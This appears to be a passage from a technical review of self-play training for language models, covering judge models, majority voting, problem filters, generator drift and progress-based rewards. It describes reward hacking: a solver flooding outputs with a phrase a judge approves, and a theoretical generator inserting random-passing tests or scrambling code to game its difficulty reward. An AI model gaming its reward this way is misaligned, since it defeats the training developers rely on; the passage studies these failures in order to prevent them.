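**A judging model** can assess almost any answer and reject ambiguous questions. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as generator, solver and judge. The judge marks answers without a key and excludes questions with a quality score below 0.7. Training rewards the judge only for correct formatting, not directly for accurate judgments. The system still improved a 3-billion-parameter model by an average of 4.54% on several benchmarks.

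Judging models tend to accept too many wrong answers. In one comparison from Gupta and Joshi's survey, a judging model accepted 33.6% of wrong maths answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. A solver can also learn to exploit a judge's errors. In one case, 94% of a solver's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to approve. Judges are least reliable on hard problems. One judge without an answer key rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest quarter.

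**Majority vote** needs only the solver's own answers. It filters out occasional slips, but not a wrong answer that the solver gives more often than the right one.

### Why majority votes fail at the frontier

Huang and colleagues measured how often R-Zero's majority-vote answers were correct for Qwen3-4B, using stronger models as references.

| Round | Correct according to GPT-4o | Correct according to Gemini |
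|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | – | 42% |

As the generator's questions got harder, the solver's most common answer was right less often. Both sets of figures fall steadily, although the reference models can also be wrong.

Suppose a question has two plausible answers. If the solver picks the right one 90% of the time, a vote among ten attempts almost always selects it. At 50%, the vote is no better than a coin toss. At 40%, the right answer wins an outright majority only 17% of the time, and many more attempts would lower that chance. R-Zero rewards its generator most when half of the attempts agree, but on a two-answer question the vote carries no information at that point. Votes work better when the wrong answers are scattered, since the right answer can then win with a small share of the votes.

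Scattered answers also limit the damage from a wrong label. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of majority labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of rewards were correct, because most wrong attempts didn't match the wrong label and were still marked wrong. R-Zero's filter removes much of this protection because it requires at least three of the ten attempts to match the label. When the label is wrong, at least 30% of the attempts are wrong answers marked as correct.

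Training then makes the most common answer even more common, whether or not it is correct. In another majority-vote experiment in the survey, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in roughly 260 updates, while the average reward kept rising.

Wrong labels probably don't explain all of R-Zero's eventual decline. Huang and colleagues found that a 0.6-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate when 71% of its labels were correct, whereas the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. They suggest that training only on self-generated data may also reduce variety or amplify the model's biases.

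### Comparing a weak and a strong model

A stronger model can help separate hard problems from broken ones. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used this method on problems from six fields, including maths, programming and science. A weak model with 7 billion parameters and a strong one with 30 billion each made 16 attempts at every problem. The filter dropped a problem in any of these cases:

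- The weak model solved it at least 15 times.
- The strong model never solved it.
- The weak model solved it more often than the strong one. Such problems often had a wrong key, which the weak model may have memorised.
- In maths, the strong model solved at least 75% of its attempts and led by no more than 6 in 16.
- In science, where the data and checker were less reliable, the strong model's pass rate wasn't at least 50 percentage points higher.

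The gap between the models is useful because many faults affect both equally. Each model would get about half of a set of coin-flip questions right. The science rule would remove more than 99% of these questions, but about 54% would pass the maths rules, because the strong model rarely reaches 75% by guessing. A wide gap doesn't prove that a problem is sound, since the stronger model may be better at guessing the answer in a faulty key.

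The filter also discards some good problems. If the strong model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 44% chance of failing all 16. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) shows how unstable such labels can be. 128 pooled attempts identified 292 problems as hard. Single runs identified about half of these, and a published rule combining five runs identified only 74.

Cheng and colleagues compared training on filtered and unfiltered maths problems. Filtering raised accuracy from 15.8% to 21.7% on AIME 2024 and from 52.1% to 58.4% on AMC, another maths competition. It lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 73.1% on the programming benchmark HumanEval. The filter removed easy problems along with suspect ones, so this comparison can't show how much the solver gained from better answer keys.

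*Magistral* (2025) adds a check on the answer key. It samples 16 answers to each problem and drops the problem if most of them agree with each other but contradict the key. This works if the majority answer is usually right. It would also drop a problem with a correct key if most attempts made the same mistake.

### When no stronger model exists

The developer of the strongest available model can't use this comparison on problems at that model's own frontier. Voting over more attempts doesn't replace it, because that reduces chance errors but not mistakes the attempts share. Even the audit of SWE-Gym relied on models much stronger than the solver to write alternative fixes.

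One option is to train the judge along with the solver. In J-Zero, Chu and colleagues build pairs of responses without using the judge to rank them. They assume that the solver's answer is better than one from the generator, which hasn't been trained to answer, and that an answer assembled from solved subtasks is better than one written in a single attempt. J-Zero kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the systems they compared it with got worse after two. But either assumption can be wrong for a particular pair, and the better answer may still be incorrect.

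Developers can also add a little outside evidence. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the generator human-written examples and trains the solver on a mixture of human and generated problems. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment where obtaining correct labels for 20% of problems kept a majority-vote system from collapsing, but only when the developers chose those problems deliberately instead of at random.

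They also describe a system that translated the majority answer into Lean and tried to prove it. About 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, and models trained with it performed about as well as models trained with true answer keys, averaging 35.40 against 35.56 in one case. The method needs a faithful translation and a proof that the system can find, and both are harder to get for harder problems.

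## How generators drift towards useless problems

A filter that selects for middling pass rates lets in some problems by accident that the solver can only guess at, and some with wrong answer keys. Training a generator with a difficulty reward can make this worse, because the reward depends only on the solver's measured pass rate. Training pushes the generator towards any problems that produce the target pass rate, so it can earn the highest possible reward even if the solver learns nothing from them.

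### Two ways to win without teaching

In an appendix on Self-play SWE-RL, Wei and colleagues describe two strategies that a capable enough generator could use to do this. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't report that their own attacker found either one.

One strategy for the attacker is to let chance decide the outcome. With eight attempts per bug, its average reward is highest when the true pass rate is about 0.26. If it could edit the tests, it could add one that passes at random 26% of the time. Whatever the solver did, the attacker's reward would then average 0.37, the highest average the formula allows, and the solver's updates would be pure noise.

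Obvious rules against this are easy to get around:

- If a test must give the same result every time, it can compute a random-looking number from the text of the solver's code. Running the same repair twice then reveals nothing, but different repairs still pass or fail as if by chance.
- If the original code must pass, the test can recognise that code and let it through.
- If the attacker can't change the tests, it can put the random failure in the program itself, then scramble the whole codebase so that the solver can't find it.

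Wei and colleagues think such tricks are hard to rule out as long as the attacker can write arbitrary programs. They add that even a superintelligent attacker might not find them if it didn't know how its own training worked.

The other strategy, called tunnel vision, needs no access to tests or programs. The generator sticks to one kind of problem with an adjustable difficulty, such as long multiplication, and makes the numbers longer as the solver improves. It can also chain tasks together and require the solver to get all of them right. If the solver gets each task right 90% of the time, a chain of 13 has a pass rate of 25%. If the solver improves to 99%, a chain of 134 brings the pass rate back to 26%. The solver learns something at first, but it can't keep improving at one task forever, and nothing pushes the generator to try another.

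### Adding a guide

Bailey and colleagues saw something close to tunnel vision in practice. In Self-Guided Self-Play, their system for proving 3,323 Lean theorems, a guide grades each simpler theorem that the generator derives from an unsolved one, and this grade scales the generator's difficulty reward. The guide is a copy of the starting model, which they fine-tuned to produce grades in the right format and then kept fixed. It judges three things:

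- relevance to the unsolved theorem, from 0 to 5
- redundant assumptions, 0 for none and 1 for some
- complexity of the conclusion, from 0 to 4.

The grade is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

with a minimum of zero. A statement with a complexity of 3 or 4 gets zero however relevant it is. A directly useful lemma with a relevance of 4, one simple conclusion and no redundant assumptions gets 7 out of a possible 8. If the generator buries the same lemma in a list of unrelated alternatives, the grade is 0.

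The solver was DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. After 6.3 million attempts, it had proved more of the theorems than the 671-billion-parameter version proves in four attempts at each. But the smaller model made far more attempts, about 1,900 per theorem counting those on generated statements, and its total includes every theorem it proved at least once during training.

The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems is more informative. Bailey and colleagues tuned three algorithms without a generator and used the best as their baseline. Self-play stayed ahead of it throughout and had a 7% higher projected ceiling. It also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that the baseline never proved. That figure slightly overstates self-play's advantage, because self-play had 8 million attempts and the baseline had 4 million. Even a second run of the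 baseline would probably have proved a few theorems that the first missed.

### What happened without each part

Bailey and colleagues then removed parts of the system. The ceiling in the table is the share of theorems the solver would eventually prove, estimated from a curve fitted to its progress.

| Version | Generator sees an unsolved theorem | Generator trains | Guide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
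| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Best, with a ceiling of 67.1% |
| No guide | Yes | Yes | No | Second, with a ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen generator | Yes | No | No | Third, but better than the baseline |
| No target theorems | No | Yes | No | No better than the baseline |

Without the guide, the generator began producing many more provable statements after about 4 million attempts, but the extra statements didn't help the solver prove more of the original theorems. More than 80% of the extra statements had either-or conclusions, compared with less than 10% of the original theorems, and their conclusions had grown to nearly ten times the normal length. For one unsolved theorem about side lengths, the guided generator wrote a version that assumed an order for the sides, a useful step towards a proof by cases, while the unguided generator wrote a convoluted string of alternatives.

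Either-or statements probably suit a difficulty reward because the generator can adjust their difficulty by adding parts, much as it could add digits to a multiplication problem. "A or B or C" is true if any one part is true, so adding parts can't make a true statement false, but it makes it harder for the solver to work out which part to prove.

The guide's measured benefit is small. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve to random halves of the data from their main run, the ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. If both ceilings are equally uncertain, the standard deviation of the difference is about 1.6 points, as large as the gap between 67.1% and 65.5%. Refitting one run also doesn't measure how much the result would vary between runs. The better evidence for the guide is that the solver did better with it than without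 it at every point in training.

The guide also depends on a good deal of human judgment. Bailey and colleagues read the problems generated in a long trial run, noted their flaws, and then wrote the guide's instructions to mark those flaws down, so it's unsurprising that the guided generator avoided long either-or conclusions. A longer run might produce flaws that the instructions don't mention, and Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed guide won't be enough for the hardest problems.

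Showing the generator an unsolved theorem made a much bigger difference than the guide. Without a guide, a generator shown unsolved theorems clearly beat the baseline. When the generator was instead prompted for a theorem from a random area of mathematics, it still produced many statements that were hard for the solver, but they were useless for proving the targets. This is the clearest experimental sign that a problem can be difficult without being relevant.

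Training the generator on difficulty alone also worked better than freezing it, even though the trained generator eventually degenerated. This is more encouraging for difficulty rewards than the result from Self-play SWE-RL, where removing the difficulty reward hardly mattered. But some of the benefit may have come from better formatting. At the start, only 51.5% of the generator's answers were formatted so that the system could extract a theorem. Training raised this share, while about half of the frozen generator's answers remained unusable.

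### When the solver stops varying its answers

The loop can also break down on the solver's side. A difficulty reward works only if the solver succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, which requires some randomness in its answers. The usual measure of this randomness is entropy, which is high when the solver spreads its probability over many next tokens and near zero when it almost always picks the same one.

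Suppose a solver has a pass rate of 40% on each of 100 problems, so every problem has a learnability of 0.24. Now suppose the solver becomes deterministic, always solving the same 40 problems and failing the other 60. Its average accuracy is still 40%, but every problem now has a learnability of zero. The generator gets no reward for any of them, so it has no information about which to make more of.

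Bailey and colleagues observed this when they trained the solver with CISPO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares each attempt with its group's average. The solver's entropy collapsed quickly, pass rates clustered at 0 and 1, and the generator stopped learning. The projected ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO with no generator.

Bailey and colleagues' usual algorithm leaves out statements that the solver already proves more than half the time, so training stops pushing the solver towards certainty on them. The solver's entropy stayed stable in self-play but declined slowly when they used the same algorithm without a generator. New statements therefore seem to help keep the solver's answers varied, which gives the generator a useful reward. Bailey and colleagues suggest that CISPO might also work with an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

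### Real examples as anchors

The most common remedy for a drifting generator is to give it real material to work from. R-Zero's generator has none, and *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* tracks how its questions change during training. A measure of their variety, based on the number of different word pairs, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 updates. It later recovered, but only because the questions had become far longer, and longer texts contain more different word pairs. The questions also became harder, which the paper attributes mainly to their length.

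The paper's own system, R-Few, puts up to five human-written examples in the generator's prompt. It draws them from 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web. The variety and length of the generator's questions stayed steady. The table shows average scores on nine maths and general reasoning benchmarks. General-Reasoner was trained on all of WebInstruct, and the SPICE figures come from the SPICE paper.

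| Training | Real data | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few | 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few | 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | Large collection of documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | All of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

All the systems with real data beat R-Zero, and a few thousand examples gave much of the benefit of the full collection. But R-Few also trains the solver directly on the human-written questions and gives them extra weight. The paper has no experiment that gives examples only to the solver, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from keeping the generator from drifting.

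*D²Evo* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) matches the generator's examples to the solver's current ability. In each round, the solver attempts a set of real maths problems, and the generator receives those of medium difficulty, with worked solutions, as examples for writing new ones. With Qwen3-8B, the average score on seven maths benchmarks rose from 52.5% after the first round to 55.3% after the third. When Zhang and colleagues ran R-Zero on the same model, the average fell from 51.9% to 50.4%. In *D²Evo*, too, the solver trained on the real problems as well as the generated ones, and GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, checked the answers to the generated ones.

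A cleaner test changed only the choice of examples. With examples of random difficulty, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.1%, 2.2 points lower than with the original selection. It scored slightly higher, 53.6%, when it trained only on the middling real problems. The 4-billion-parameter model also lost about 2 points with random examples, but it still benefited from the generated problems. Badly chosen examples can therefore cancel much of a generator's benefit.

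In R-Zero, answers became less reliable as the questions got harder, but anchoring seems to have avoided this in D²Evo. Zhang and colleagues had one fixed solver answer the D²Evo generator's questions from all three rounds and compared its majority vote with GPT-5.2's answers. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the two agreed on 66% of first-round questions and 75% of third-round questions, while the starting model's failure rate on the questions rose from 46% to 71%.

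In programming, Choi and colleagues used 900 reference bugs to stop an attacker from drifting towards unrealistic ones. They scored each of the attacker's edits by its similarity to the closest reference edits, then subtracted the recent average score for all the attacker's bugs. A bug therefore earned a realism bonus only if it was more realistic than that average. They also capped the bonus, so the attacker couldn't make up for an invalid or badly calibrated bug by imitating a real one.

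### Source material needs checks too

A document or codebase gives the generator far more variety than a handful of examples, but the generator can still write tasks that don't use it. SPICE and Self-play SWE-RL both use such material. SCOPE (2026), which creates open-ended tasks from documents, found that without quality checks its generator started to write generic tasks unrelated to the document, and these still earned the difficulty reward. SCOPE therefore uses a fixed copy of the starting model to reject poor tasks.

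*Survive or Collapse* (2026) suggests that what enters the solver's training matters more than the generator's reward. In its experiments, the solver predicted the output of programs written either in Python or in a tiny language with 15 operations. In both languages, removing the filter on generated tasks led to an irreversible collapse under every combination of rewards. The collapse came sooner when the generator's reward used true answers but the solver's didn't, so giving only the generator accurate information can make matters worse.

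### Paying for variety

A more direct remedy is to reward variety. R-Zero penalizes repetition, yet its questions still became less varied during training. A penalty that compares questions only with others in the same batch doesn't stop the whole batch from drifting, and one based on wording may miss questions that repeat an idea in different words.

Other systems reward variety in what the problems require. *RISE* (2026), which generates questions about images, adds a bonus for covering different skills. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) trains models to turn practical planning problems into mathematics. Its generator sees a changing set of reference problems, which discourages it from always writing the same kind of problem, such as a manufacturing problem with three constraints. The generator is also rewarded for the structure of its problems, which worked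 better than a reward based on the solver's pass rate. *CompassPlay* (2026) uses a novelty factor because its generator otherwise learned to copy the theorems in its prompt.

None of these measures fully solves the problem. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, an overview from November 2026, still lists loss of variety as an open problem, especially for tasks without an automatic checker. Generators tend to produce tidy, familiar tasks and neglect rarer ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors or logical paradoxes.

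### A theory of spreading through theorems

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, ask when a generator could keep finding new and varied material. They picture all theorems as points in a network. A solver knows a theorem if its pass rate is at least some threshold q, and two theorems can be neighbours only if no solver's pass rates on them differ by more than q/2. Their training loop has four steps:

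1. Train the solver on theorems with known proofs until it knows all but a small share ε of them.
2. Replace each theorem with a randomly chosen neighbour.
3. Let the solver attempt the new theorems. If it knew the old theorem, its pass rate on the neighbour is at least q/2, so it will find a proof in a reasonable number of attempts. Discard theorems with lower pass rates.
4. Repeat the process with the new theorems and their proofs.

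The result depends on how well connected the network is. Suppose that for any finite set of theorems, at least a share 1/κ of the links from its members lead outside the set. If ε is below 1/(2κ²), the number of theorems the solver knows after t rounds is at least a constant times

[(1 − ε)/(1 − 1/(2κ²))]^(2t).

The guaranteed minimum grows exponentially. For example, if every theorem has four neighbours and the links never form a loop, κ is 2. With ε at 5%, the minimum grows by about 18% per round.

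The condition can fail for long multiplication. Suppose each problem's only neighbours are the ones with one digit more and one digit fewer. A stretch of 100 consecutive problems has about 200 links, but at most two lead out of it. The share of links that lead out approaches zero as the stretch gets longer, so no value of κ satisfies the condition and the theorem gives no guarantee.

The number of theorems could grow exponentially even if they were all variations on one idea. Chen and Li therefore propose measuring diversity by counting all the theorems within τ steps of any theorem the solver has learned. For example, a solver whose six theorems are spread over two clusters can reach more new theorems than a solver whose six are all in one cluster, so it counts as more diverse.

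The generator can't compute this count directly, so they give it a substitute. Pick a theorem from the training set, take τ random steps, and let m(x) be the probability of ending at theorem x. Let π(x) be the share of time that an endless random walk would spend there. The diversity of the training set is

1/Σ[m(x)²/π(x)],

where the sum covers all theorems. It is low when the walks keep ending in the same small region, and reaches its maximum of 1 when they cover the network as evenly as an endless walk would. The improved generator favours neighbours that increase this number, which in practice means neighbours that lead to different regions.

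Suppose the network consists of clusters of 100 theorems. Each theorem links to the other 99 in its cluster and to one theorem in each of four other clusters. A random walk leaves its cluster on only 4 of every 103 steps, or 3.9%. Chen and Li prove that for large clusters of this kind, the improved generator leaves its cluster on about four of every five steps, so it spreads across the network much sooner.

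The theory explains precisely why a stream of new problems can be either productive or repetitive. Its assumptions are hard to meet, though, because a developer would need a way to list a theorem's neighbours and be sure that pass rates change only gradually between them. Under the theory, a generator also benefits from spreading in every direction. But in Bailey and colleagues' experiments, a generator with no particular target was useless for proving the theorems they cared about, so a generator would need both diversity and relevance to the target problems.

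### How far to let the generator move

In chess or Go, more self-play produces stronger players because each player's best strategy is what the developer wants. A generator's best strategy, however, may be to produce random tests or extremely long multiplications. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend stopping its training well before it reaches that strategy. The generator should work from large and varied real data and stay close to the behaviour its instructions produce. It can still learn to pass the validity checks and estimate difficulty roughly.

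Wei and colleagues are more pessimistic about using self-play to improve ordinary language. When two models only talk to each other, nothing keeps their language intelligible to people, and a strategy that works against a copy of the model can fail against a human. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. A purely self-interested player accepts any positive offer, but people often reject unfair ones. Wei and colleagues suggest that any self-play meant to improve natural language would need continued contact with how people currently write.

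Bailey and colleagues didn't test different limits on the generator's movement, but freezing the generator amounts to the strictest limit. Their frozen generator couldn't drift, but it ran out of useful problems and finished behind a generator that drifted badly. Drift also took about 4 million attempts to become serious in that experiment, whereas R-Zero's questions lost much of their variety within 50 updates. The two systems differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the difference in speed is that Bailey and colleagues' generator always had an unsolved theorem in its prompt. A developer who gives the generator a similar target can probably let it learn for much longer.

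## Rewarding a generator for the solver's progress

A difficulty reward is the same for two problems with the same pass rate, even if only one of them prepares the solver for the target problems. A more direct approach is to reward the generator when the solver improves on the target problems.

### Same pass rate, different value

In *GradAlign*, Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) built a case in which pass rates are badly misleading. For half of a collection of maths problems, they replaced the checker with a coin toss, so the solver's pass rate on those was about 50% whatever it wrote. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter solver on the problems with pass rates closest to 50%, coin-toss problems made up 82% of the selection at the start and 87% after 100 steps. The solver averaged 15.2% on competition problems, compared with 37.2% when they chose the training problems at random.

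Their own method favours problems whose gradient points in nearly the same direction as the average gradient of a few trusted target problems. The gradient of a coin-toss problem is mostly noise, so it rarely lines up with that average. Coin tosses made up 18% of the problems this method chose at the start and 30% later, and its solver averaged 44.4%.

Pass rates can also be misleading when every problem is sound. In a second experiment, the target was Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a total. Countdown problems made up 12% of the collection, but the starting model rarely solved them, so selecting problems with pass rates near 50% left most of them out. The solver trained on that selection reached 15.2% on Countdown, compared with 34.0% for the gradient method. On an ordinary collection of web questions, the differences were much smaller, with averages of 47.1% for the gradient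 method, 45.0% for random selection and 44.3% for selecting pass rates near 50%.

### Learning progress before language models

In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017), Graves, Bellemare and colleagues used measured improvement to choose among a fixed set of tasks. They credit the term "learning progress" to Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues (2007). Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a related reward for curiosity in 1991.

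The simplest measure from Graves and colleagues, prediction gain, is the network's error on an example before an update minus its error on that example afterwards. They show that, to a first approximation, its average is the true progress on the task plus a term for how much the gradient varies between examples. Prediction gain therefore favours noisy tasks. Target prediction gain avoids this by measuring the change on a fresh example from the target task. It is closer to what a developer wants, but Graves and colleagues warn that it is very noisy. Early in training, the network may also be unable to improve on a hard target whichever task it practises, in which case the measure doesn't distinguish useful tasks from useless ones.

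In one experiment, the network had to repeat a sequence of random bits a given number of times, and the tasks were 169 combinations of length and repeats. Training only on the hardest combination failed completely. The network learned somewhat faster when tasks were chosen by target prediction gain than when they were chosen at random, and much worse when they were chosen for large gradients. Graves and colleagues called random choice a surprisingly strong benchmark, and concluded that progress is best measured on the examples used for training instead of on a distant target.

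### SOAR: a training run to score each set of questions

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, measured progress on the target anyway. In their system, SOAR, the generator and the solver start as copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. One round has five steps:

1. The generator writes 256 maths questions with answers, without seeing any target problems. The system divides them into four sets of 64.
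2. Four copies of the solver train on each set for ten updates, which makes 16 short training runs.
3. Every trained copy answers the same 64 target problems. A set's reward is the average accuracy of its four copies minus the solver's accuracy before the training.
4. All 64 questions in a set get that set's reward, and the generator's update makes questions like those in the better sets more probable.
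5. The system discards the trained copies and starts the next round from the original solver.

The fifth step has an exception when the reward, averaged over recent rounds, exceeds one percentage point. The system then saves the best set and keeps a copy trained on it as the new starting solver. Later sets have to improve on this stronger solver, so the generator can't keep getting rewarded for teaching the same thing.

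The reward contains little information. A gain of one percentage point on 64 problems is less than one extra correct answer, and a round yields at most four different rewards for 256 questions. Averaging over four copies of the solver removes some of the noise.

The model had failed each target problem in all 128 attempts. Sundaram and colleagues found 719 such problems in MATH and 1,428 in HARP, another collection of competition problems, and used half of each set for training and half for testing. After up to 200 rounds, they trained fresh solvers on the saved questions together with the target training problems. The table gives pass@32, the share of test problems that a solver gets right at least once in 32 attempts.

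| Solver's training | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| Target problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Target problems and questions from a difficulty-rewarded generator | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| Target problems and SOAR's saved questions | 18.9% | 12.3% |
| Target problems and 128 ordinary MATH problems | 21.8% | 11.9% |
| Target problems and 6,750 ordinary MATH problems | 22.0% | 16.2% |

SOAR's questions raised scores by 9.3 points on MATH and 4.2 points (before rounding) on HARP, compared with training on the target problems alone. They also raised pass@32 from 6.9% to between 10.6% and 12.0% on hard problems from OlympiadBench, which SOAR had not used as a target. The solver that SOAR kept at the end of its rounds had trained only on generated questions and reached 18.1% on MATH and 11.8% on HARP.

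The solvers still failed most of the time, with single-attempt accuracy on MATH rising from 0.5% to 1.7%. Training on a random sample of 128 ordinary MATH problems also gave better results on MATH than training on SOAR's questions, and about the same results on HARP. SOAR is therefore most useful where nobody has written suitable easier problems.

The trained generator was no better than the original model at solving the target problems. It had learned to write useful practice questions for problems that it still couldn't solve.

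### Why pass@32 starts above zero

Sundaram and colleagues kept only MATH problems that the untrained model had failed 128 times, but it still solved 7.5% of the test problems within 32 attempts because they made fresh attempts for the test. A model that solves a problem once in 400 attempts on average has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row and a 7.7% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 new attempts.

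On their project page, Sundaram and colleagues make a similar argument with Bayes' rule. If every pass rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, then after 128 failures there is still a 72% chance that a problem's pass@32 is at least 8%. That assumption is too optimistic for problems this hard, since under it pass@32 would average about 20%, well above the 7.5% they measured. Still, SOAR started with a solver that had rare successes on some target problems, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work if the solver had no chance at all.

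### The comparison with a difficulty reward

Sundaram and colleagues also trained three generators with a difficulty reward. To compare them fairly with SOAR, they drew 128 new questions from each trained generator instead of using SOAR's saved sets. Pass@32 on MATH was 19.1% with SOAR's generators and 14.1% with the difficulty-rewarded ones. Results varied twice as much with the difficulty reward, and one of the three generators trained with it wrote questions that produced little or no progress on any of the three collections.

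The difficulty-rewarded generators had also lost about 70% of their variety. The table reports variety as a Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set of 128 questions contains. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each question was well posed and whether the generator's answer was correct.

| Source of questions | Distinct ideas | Well posed | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
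| Untrained generator | 34.9 | 53.6% | 23.2% |
| Difficulty reward | 10.8 | 63.5% | 55.5% |
| SOAR's trained generators | 32.0 to 34.7 | 70.0% | 36.5% |
| SOAR's saved sets | 28.3 | 64.6% | 32.8% |

This is good evidence that a progress reward can preserve variety, but the difficulty reward in this comparison was a weak version. The project page describes it as favouring pass rates of about 50%. But according to the paper's appendix, the reward for each question was one minus the fraction of attempts that succeeded, or zero if every attempt failed. Sundaram and colleagues used 32 attempts per question, so the expected reward peaks at a true pass rate of 11%. The experiment therefore didn't test a reward that peaks at 50%.

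They also averaged the difficulty reward over each set of 64 questions, to match SOAR. This loses one of the main advantages of a difficulty reward, that it can score every question separately. The system also did not check answers, which Absolute Zero does by running programs, or penalize repetition, which R-Zero does.

Questions from the untrained generator sometimes helped as much as SOAR's, but the results were less consistent on MATH. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that the original model could already write useful questions and that SOAR made it do so more reliably.

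### Useful questions with wrong answers

Only about a third of the questions in SOAR's saved sets had correct answers. One question asks for the area of a path one metre wide around a 15 by 8 metre garden, and its saved answer, 50, is correct. Another asks for "the value of x" in f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1), which can't be found without a value for f(x), and its saved answer is 2.

Sundaram and colleagues infer that for a solver stuck on hard problems, the structure and variety of the questions matter more than correct answers. The results establish that a set can help even if most of its answers are wrong, but not that the questions with wrong answers helped. SOAR rewards whole sets, so a third of the questions may have produced most of the improvement while the rest contributed little.

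The difficulty-rewarded generators produced more correct answers than SOAR but led to worse results. Their questions were also much less varied, so this comparison can't separate the effect of correctness from the effect of variety. Sundaram and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would involve correcting the wrong answers in a saved set of questions, or removing those questions, and training new solvers on the result.

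The solver's reward may also explain part of the benefit. A correct answer earned 120 points, but a wrong one earned 10 or 20 if the solver put its final answer in a box. The solver could therefore learn to finish its reasoning within the length limit and present an answer, even from questions with wrong answer keys. Solvers trained only on target problems had the same reward, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

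The finding is also compatible with the damage Zhu and Kang measured from wrong answer keys. In the MATH experiment, the fresh solvers spent only their first 64 updates on generated questions and then moved to real problems with correct answers. Training on wrong keys for much longer could still be harmful.

### CompassPlay: estimating progress from gradients

SOAR has to train the solver 16 times to score four sets of questions. *CompassPlay* instead estimates the benefit of each question from gradients, without extra training runs. It needs some target problems with worked solutions as a reference.

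Let θ stand for the solver's parameters and L(θ) for its average loss on the reference solutions, which is low when the solver gives those solutions a high probability. Let g_ref be the gradient of L, and let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on a verified solution to a generated problem. A small training step of size η on the generated problem changes the parameters from θ to θ − ηg. By the same approximation that gave one problem's effect on another's pass rate, this step reduces L by about η(g · g_ref). The inner product can be large just because g is long, so CompassPlay divides it by the lengths of both gradients. This leaves the cosine of the angle between them:

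(g · g_ref)/(‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖).

The generator's reward is this cosine, which lies between −1 and 1. Suppose there are only two parameters and g_ref is (1, 0). A problem with the gradient (3, 4) has an inner product of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, while one with the gradient (2, 0) has an inner product of 2 and a cosine of 1. The inner product ranks the first problem higher, although the larger component of its gradient is perpendicular to g_ref. In single runs, the cosine beat the inner product by 2.3 points on coding and 3.0 on maths. Yang and colleagues also got better results with the cosine when choosing existing problems.

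CompassPlay still uses the pass rate, because only problems that the solver gets right on some attempts and wrong on others can earn the cosine reward. It then uses the gradient to rank those problems.

The estimate is for a training step that imitates a worked solution, but the solver trains by reinforcement learning. Using reinforcement-learning gradients for both the generated and the reference problems would match that training more closely, but in a single run this gave lower accuracy and took 161 GPU-hours instead of 93.

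### CompassPlay against the difficulty reward

The main experiment used Absolute Zero's programming tasks and changed only the generator's reward. One 7-billion-parameter model served as both generator and solver, and the reference was 32 MATH problems with solutions. The averages below cover three coding and five maths benchmarks, and the ± figures are standard deviations over three runs.

| Generator's reward | Coding | Maths |
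|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| None (one run) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty, as in Absolute Zero | 56.9% ± 0.7 | 47.7% ± 1.1 |
| Cosine | 58.4% ± 0.2 | 50.4% ± 2.9 |

The cosine reward beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding and about 2.7 on maths. With only three runs each, the coding gain is about 3.5 standard errors and the maths gain about 1.5, so the maths gain is less certain even though it is larger. The cosine reward also used information from 32 maths problems that the difficulty reward didn't have, and the comparison can't show how much of the improvement could have come from using those problems in another way.

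On maths, the difficulty reward did no better than giving the generator no reward. The generator without a reward still changed during training, because it shared its parameters with the solver. This no-reward baseline is a single run, and the 0.3-point gap is well within the variation between runs, so the difficulty reward might still have a small benefit. On coding, the difficulty reward was 1.9 points ahead of the no-reward baseline. These results agree with the small effect of difficulty rewards in Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL.

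Calculating the gradients lengthened each training step from 163 to 222 seconds. After 69 GPU-hours each, the cosine reward led the difficulty reward by only 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on maths, and at 60 hours it was slightly behind on coding. It reached its full lead after 95 hours, but the difficulty runs had stopped at 71.

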